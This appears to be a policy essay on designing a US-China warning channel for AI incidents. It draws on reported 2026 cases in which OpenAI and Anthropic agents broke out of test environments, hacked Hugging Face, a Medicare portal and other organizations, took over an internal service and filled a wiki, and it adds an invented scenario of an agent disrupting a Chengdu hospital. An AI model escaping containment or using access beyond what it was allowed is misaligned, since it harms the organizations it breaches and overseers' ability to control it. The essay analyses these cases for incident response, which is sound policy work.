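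| Three organizations (Anthropic) | From April | July 24 | Anthropic sent notices July 27 | By July 31 |
| Three companies (Google) | May | No date reported | No date reported | By September 24 |

Hugging Face caught the intrusion, stopped it and published an account on July 16. It also reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Neither company realized that the attackers were OpenAI's agents.

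According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was following up an alert about its own network on July 20 when it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had saved. It asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI then told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible.

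The Medicare warning was much slower. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, during a review of past training and testing. On September 10 the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Nobody read the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about the breach until nine days after the email arrived.

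Anthropic began reviewing its records on July 23, after OpenAI's announcement, and by the next day had found three cases in which Claude models entered real organizations' systems during security tests. The earliest dated from April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Anthropic sent notices to all three organizations on July 27 but reached only two. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three had not noticed anything.

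Google's case is the least documented. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report, dates it to May but gives no dates for Google's discovery or notices.

### The sender has to know first

In all three cases with known dates, the developer took longer to discover the incident than to report it. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to recognize that the agents were its own, and told Hugging Face the same day. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest case and then three days to send notices. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it.

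A sender cannot use a channel to warn of an incident it does not yet know about. If OpenAI had had a perfect line to the Australian prime minister's office and used it on August 12, the office would have learned of the breach 38 days sooner, but still 54 days after it happened.

Sometimes one part of an organization knows about a problem and the rest does not. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, staff responding to a security alert traced it to agents under test and decided that the test could continue. On July 5, they found that agents had taken over an internal software service, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand how much the agents were communicating with one another. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signs could have led to a faster response.

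Victims often can't detect an incident without a warning from the developer. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at an Australian parliamentary hearing that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why the government's systems had missed it.

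Kwon said OpenAI had stayed silent for 29 days because it wanted more facts before speaking to those affected. He told the hearing that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information," as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). OpenAI also began monitoring its training runs in real time, which Kwon said had allowed it to alert the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This is a single case, described by the company under investigation. OpenAI had changed both its monitoring and its rule for when to speak, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate, but it could not have warned the state within 48 hours if it had still needed weeks to notice the breach.

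### What links developers now

Developers can already share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. Little is public about how they use the agreement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* gives one example. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration built classifiers, or automatic filters, to guard against nuclear misuse, and other developers are receiving the method through the Forum.

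Warnings about intrusions need to be shared quickly, while defensive methods can take months to share without much harm. The Forum distinguishes between sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them, and Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* borrows these distinctions for its proposed channel between governments. The classifiers are an example of information sharing. There is no public sign that the Forum helped with incident reporting in July, since Anthropic began its review after OpenAI's public announcement.

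That announcement was still an effective warning. Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it needed only a day to find cases it had missed since April. Developers may therefore benefit from warnings about incidents that don't involve them. OpenAI also reports that its models reached the internet because of a faulty setup in tests run by Irregular, which was also Anthropic's partner in its three cases. A private warning from whichever developer noticed first might have protected the other.

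Developers do warn others quickly about ordinary software flaws. On July 6, a day after discovering that agents had taken over the internal service, OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw the agents had used. Security researchers have spent decades settling whom to tell about a flaw, what to include in the report and how long to keep it secret.

No such routine exists for agents that misbehave. OpenAI said the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning AI behavior its developers did not intend, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The statement followed news that its agents had filled a German wiki and that its leaders had known about it for weeks. The EU code of practice that OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki incident did not fit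 neatly into either category, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

Governments need this domestic reporting for a warning channel more than companies do, because a government usually cannot see a developer's training runs. Paul Triolo, a China technology consultant, told VOA that Washington and Beijing would each first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Elmgren and Koh accept that reporting is underdeveloped in both countries but would start on the channel anyway, because a mature reporting system could take too long to develop. They are probably right, because diplomats can negotiate procedures while legislators write reporting laws. Until those laws exist, though, the warnings governments can share will depend on what companies choose to tell them.

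### Which incidents deserve a warning

Washington and Beijing agreed on the channel in September, but by mid-November public statements about it still did not specify a threshold for using it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's argument that, without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

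Elmgren and Koh, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), define an incident as a distinct event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is compromised or misused. The event must also endanger life or property so seriously that it requires an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less accurate.

None of the 2026 incidents clearly meets this definition. The Medicare portal held combined statistics on health care use, and nobody was in danger. Triolo suggests a much lower threshold, under which an agent's unauthorized access to websites in either country would probably trigger a notice. That would cover almost every known case. But OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organizations worldwide about its agents' behavior. If only two in every 100 notices required action that night, duty officers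 would soon start leaving non-urgent notices until morning, and might delay the urgent ones too.

On September 20, the United States proposed reporting incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. This threshold would limit the number of notices, but each government decides for itself what threatens national security. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

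A threshold based on actual harm is hard to apply in the first hours, when a developer may know that its agent entered a hospital's network but not whether any patient depends on the machines connected to it. It would be easier to base urgent notices on the kind of system the agent entered, using an agreed list that includes hospitals, power grids, banks and military networks. The two governments could exchange the remaining cases in a monthly summary. Elmgren and Koh propose three tiers for using their channel. A second IAPS proposal, by Godek and Elmgren, calls for a standing dialogue to work out shared definitions and review incidents afterward. A few joint reviews would probably clarify the threshold more than a longer definition would.

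Elmgren and Koh would also use other mechanisms for clearly adversarial incidents that have been attributed to a state. That makes sense once investigators know who was responsible, but in the first hours they usually won't. The victim should therefore be able to use the channel without first deciding whether the incident was an attack.

### Who answers

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department handle the American side of the warning channel, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates developers' models for the government. The Chinese side would be handled by the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, China's main AI regulator. The arrangement resembles the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which have continued to exchange messages even when relations were very poor.

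Asia Society doubts that either country has suitable hosts, because agencies rarely have both authority and expertise in advanced models. In the United States, CAISI has no power over model releases, and its agreements with developers are voluntary. The White House forced out its new head four days into the job in April 2026, and in June officials reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing evaluations. China has no agency with clear authority to evaluate the risks of advanced models. Asia Society warns that without suitable institutions, the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process."

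This criticism applies more to talks about limiting AI than to a warning line. A duty officer can pass on the address of an affected network without evaluating a model, but does need to be able to reach someone at the right developer at any hour and get an answer. With only voluntary agreements, an American officer could ask a company to search its records but could not require it to.

Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian hosts because political disputes are more likely to disrupt military contacts. Elmgren's proposal with Godek includes civilian and military cybersecurity officials, technical staff and people from industry. It leaves military AI in the physical world to existing defense channels. A purely civilian line risks repeating the failure of 1995, when Norway's notice of a rocket launch reached the Russian Foreign Ministry but not the officers watching the radar. Civilian staff could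 run the line if they had a tested way of reaching military commanders.

Both IAPS proposals are for a communication line between two countries. This keeps the design simple, but such a line would not have helped Australia.

### What to send, and what to leave out

Hugging Face's first public notice was incomplete. It reported access to some internal datasets and credentials, and Hugging Face was still assessing the effect on customers. Later versions corrected the length of the attack, the description of the datasets and the role of a third party. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, considers this the right degree of certainty for a first notice. A format for warnings between governments should make such corrections normal, so that the receiver doesn't take them for evidence of lying. A first message could contain:

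- the time of the event and the network addresses or accounts involved, so that the receiver can search its own records;
- anything the receiver should do at once, such as disconnecting a system;
- what the sender has stopped, and what it has not yet been able to check;
- which statements the sender has confirmed and which are guesses;
- the time of the next update.

Elmgren and Koh would base a shared template on existing work, including the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents. They would limit messages to technical facts and exclude attribution, intelligence and wider disputes about AI. Nothing in the list above requires the sender to name the model, say how capable it is or explain how it got in. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations by comparing a few credentials, an account and the name of a server.

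The format of a warning matters little if nobody reads it. Elmgren and Koh want regular non-emergency exchanges to keep the line in use. OpenAI's Medicare email reached the right agency immediately but took nine days to get to the prime minister's office, which suggests that the whole route needs testing. A useful drill would time how long an unannounced practice warning took to reach a hospital administrator, rather than how long the duty officer took to acknowledge it.

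The two governments also have to agree on what the receiver may do with a warning. The receiver must be able to tell the hospital, or the warning is pointless, but every additional reader makes a leak more likely. The sender may also worry about supplying evidence against itself. Australia is considering whether the Medicare breach broke its laws, and a Chinese prosecutor might do the same after receiving a notice about an American company. A realistic rule would let the receiver use a warning immediately to protect people, ask it to wait a day before publishing, and bar it from treating the notice as an admission that the sender's government was involved. The rule would not promise immunity from prosecution, which would be unfair to victims and which few governments would grant. The delay in publishing should apply to both sides, since Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce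 the breach before they were ready.

### An invented case: a hospital goes offline

Suppose an American company is testing an agent that searches for medical data. The agent gets out of its test environment, enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu, and disrupts patient records. Nobody ordered this, and the company has not noticed. The case and the times below are invented.

| Hours after the disruption begins | Without a channel | With a channel |
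|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | The hospital switches to paper records and turns ambulances away. Investigators trace the traffic to rented servers in the United States. | The same. |
| 3–6 | Chinese officials contact the server company, which replies that its lawyers will look into it. | A Chinese duty officer sends the times and addresses to Washington and asks whether any developer recognizes them. The company finds a match and stops the agent. |
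| 7 | The agent disrupts a second hospital. | Washington reports a probable accident, lists the systems to disconnect and promises an update at hour 9. |
| 12 | The company's own monitoring catches the agent. It stops the test but wants more facts before telling anyone. | The hospital is restoring its records. |
| 18 | Chinese security officials know only that someone in the United States has attacked two hospitals. They recommend a cyberattack in return. | Officials on both sides are arguing about compensation. |
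| 24 | Beijing approves the attack. Washington learns of the accident from the company an hour later. | The two governments issue separate public statements with the same basic facts. |

The channel makes no difference for the first three hours. After that, it helps mainly because China's question leads the company to find the problem about six hours before its own monitoring would have. A victim's question can alert a sender that doesn't know about the problem, but it has to be specific. OpenAI read Hugging Face's general announcement in July and contacted Hugging Face the next day without suspecting its own agents. Only the matching credentials revealed the connection.

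The version with a channel is also optimistic. It assumes that the Chinese officer has permission to ask, that Washington can reach every likely developer within three hours, and that the company searches its records honestly. The version without one is pessimistic, because officials would also try embassies and personal contacts, and Beijing might well wait longer than a day before retaliating.

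A false message could do more harm than no message. If Washington replied at hour 4, after a hurried check, that no American developer was involved, China would have more reason to suspect a deliberate attack when it learned otherwise. Washington could send such a reply in good faith, just as OpenAI could honestly have told Hugging Face on July 17 that it knew of no connection. It would be safer to say, "We have found no match so far."

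Another dangerous error would be to say at hour 7 that the company had stopped the agent when a second copy was still running. The hospital might then reconnect its systems and lose them again. By July 23, OpenAI staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of models behind the Hugging Face attack, but on July 29 they found one more version and shut it down.

If a message arrived at hour 25, Beijing would already have approved the cyberattack. Officials there would have to decide whether to call it off while wondering why Washington had taken so long. Even a prompt message would fail if Beijing thought the accident was a cover story.

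### Leaks, cover and complacency

Some officials will object that warnings give intelligence to a rival. How much a warning reveals depends on what the victim already knows. Chengdu's investigators would have their own records of the intrusion, so they would learn little more about the agent from a message listing the systems to disconnect. A warning to a victim that has noticed nothing reveals more, because it shows that the agent could get in undetected. The rival also learns of a weakness in its defenses that the sender's intelligence agencies might prefer to exploit. The sender therefore has a reason to keep quiet about the intrusions that the victim is least able to find alone.

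The receiver's questions also reveal what it managed to detect, so a dishonest sender could report an invented incident to prompt them. Limiting replies to a fixed format would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

A state might attack deliberately and then use the channel to call it an accident. It could make the same claim through an embassy or a press release, but a channel built for accidents might make it sound more credible. How far the receiver should believe the claim depends on what comes with it. Suppose Beijing initially sees a 20 percent chance that the hospital attack was deliberate. It thinks Washington would send an apology 90 percent of the time after an accident and 60 percent of the time after a deliberate attack. An apology alone then lowers Beijing's estimate only to 14 percent. If Washington also sends information that lets the hospital recover within hours, which Beijing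 thinks a deliberate attacker would do only 10 percent of the time, the estimate falls to about 3 percent. An attacker that wanted a brief disruption could still send that information, so the receiver should grow more suspicious with each such "accident".

Complacency is harder to prevent by design, because officials may take a quiet line as a sign that nothing is happening. Suppose ten serious incidents a year cross the border. Developers detect half of them in time and report 80 percent of those to their government, which passes on 80 percent of the reports it receives. The other side will be warned of only about three of the ten incidents. Raising both reporting rates to 100 percent would increase this to five, and any further increase would require better detection.

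Anyone can download an open-weight model and use it to run agents on private servers, where the model's developer can't see what they do. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so Beijing might have fewer warnings to send than Washington even if both were equally honest. American officials could mistake the difference for concealment unless the two governments had discussed it beforehand.
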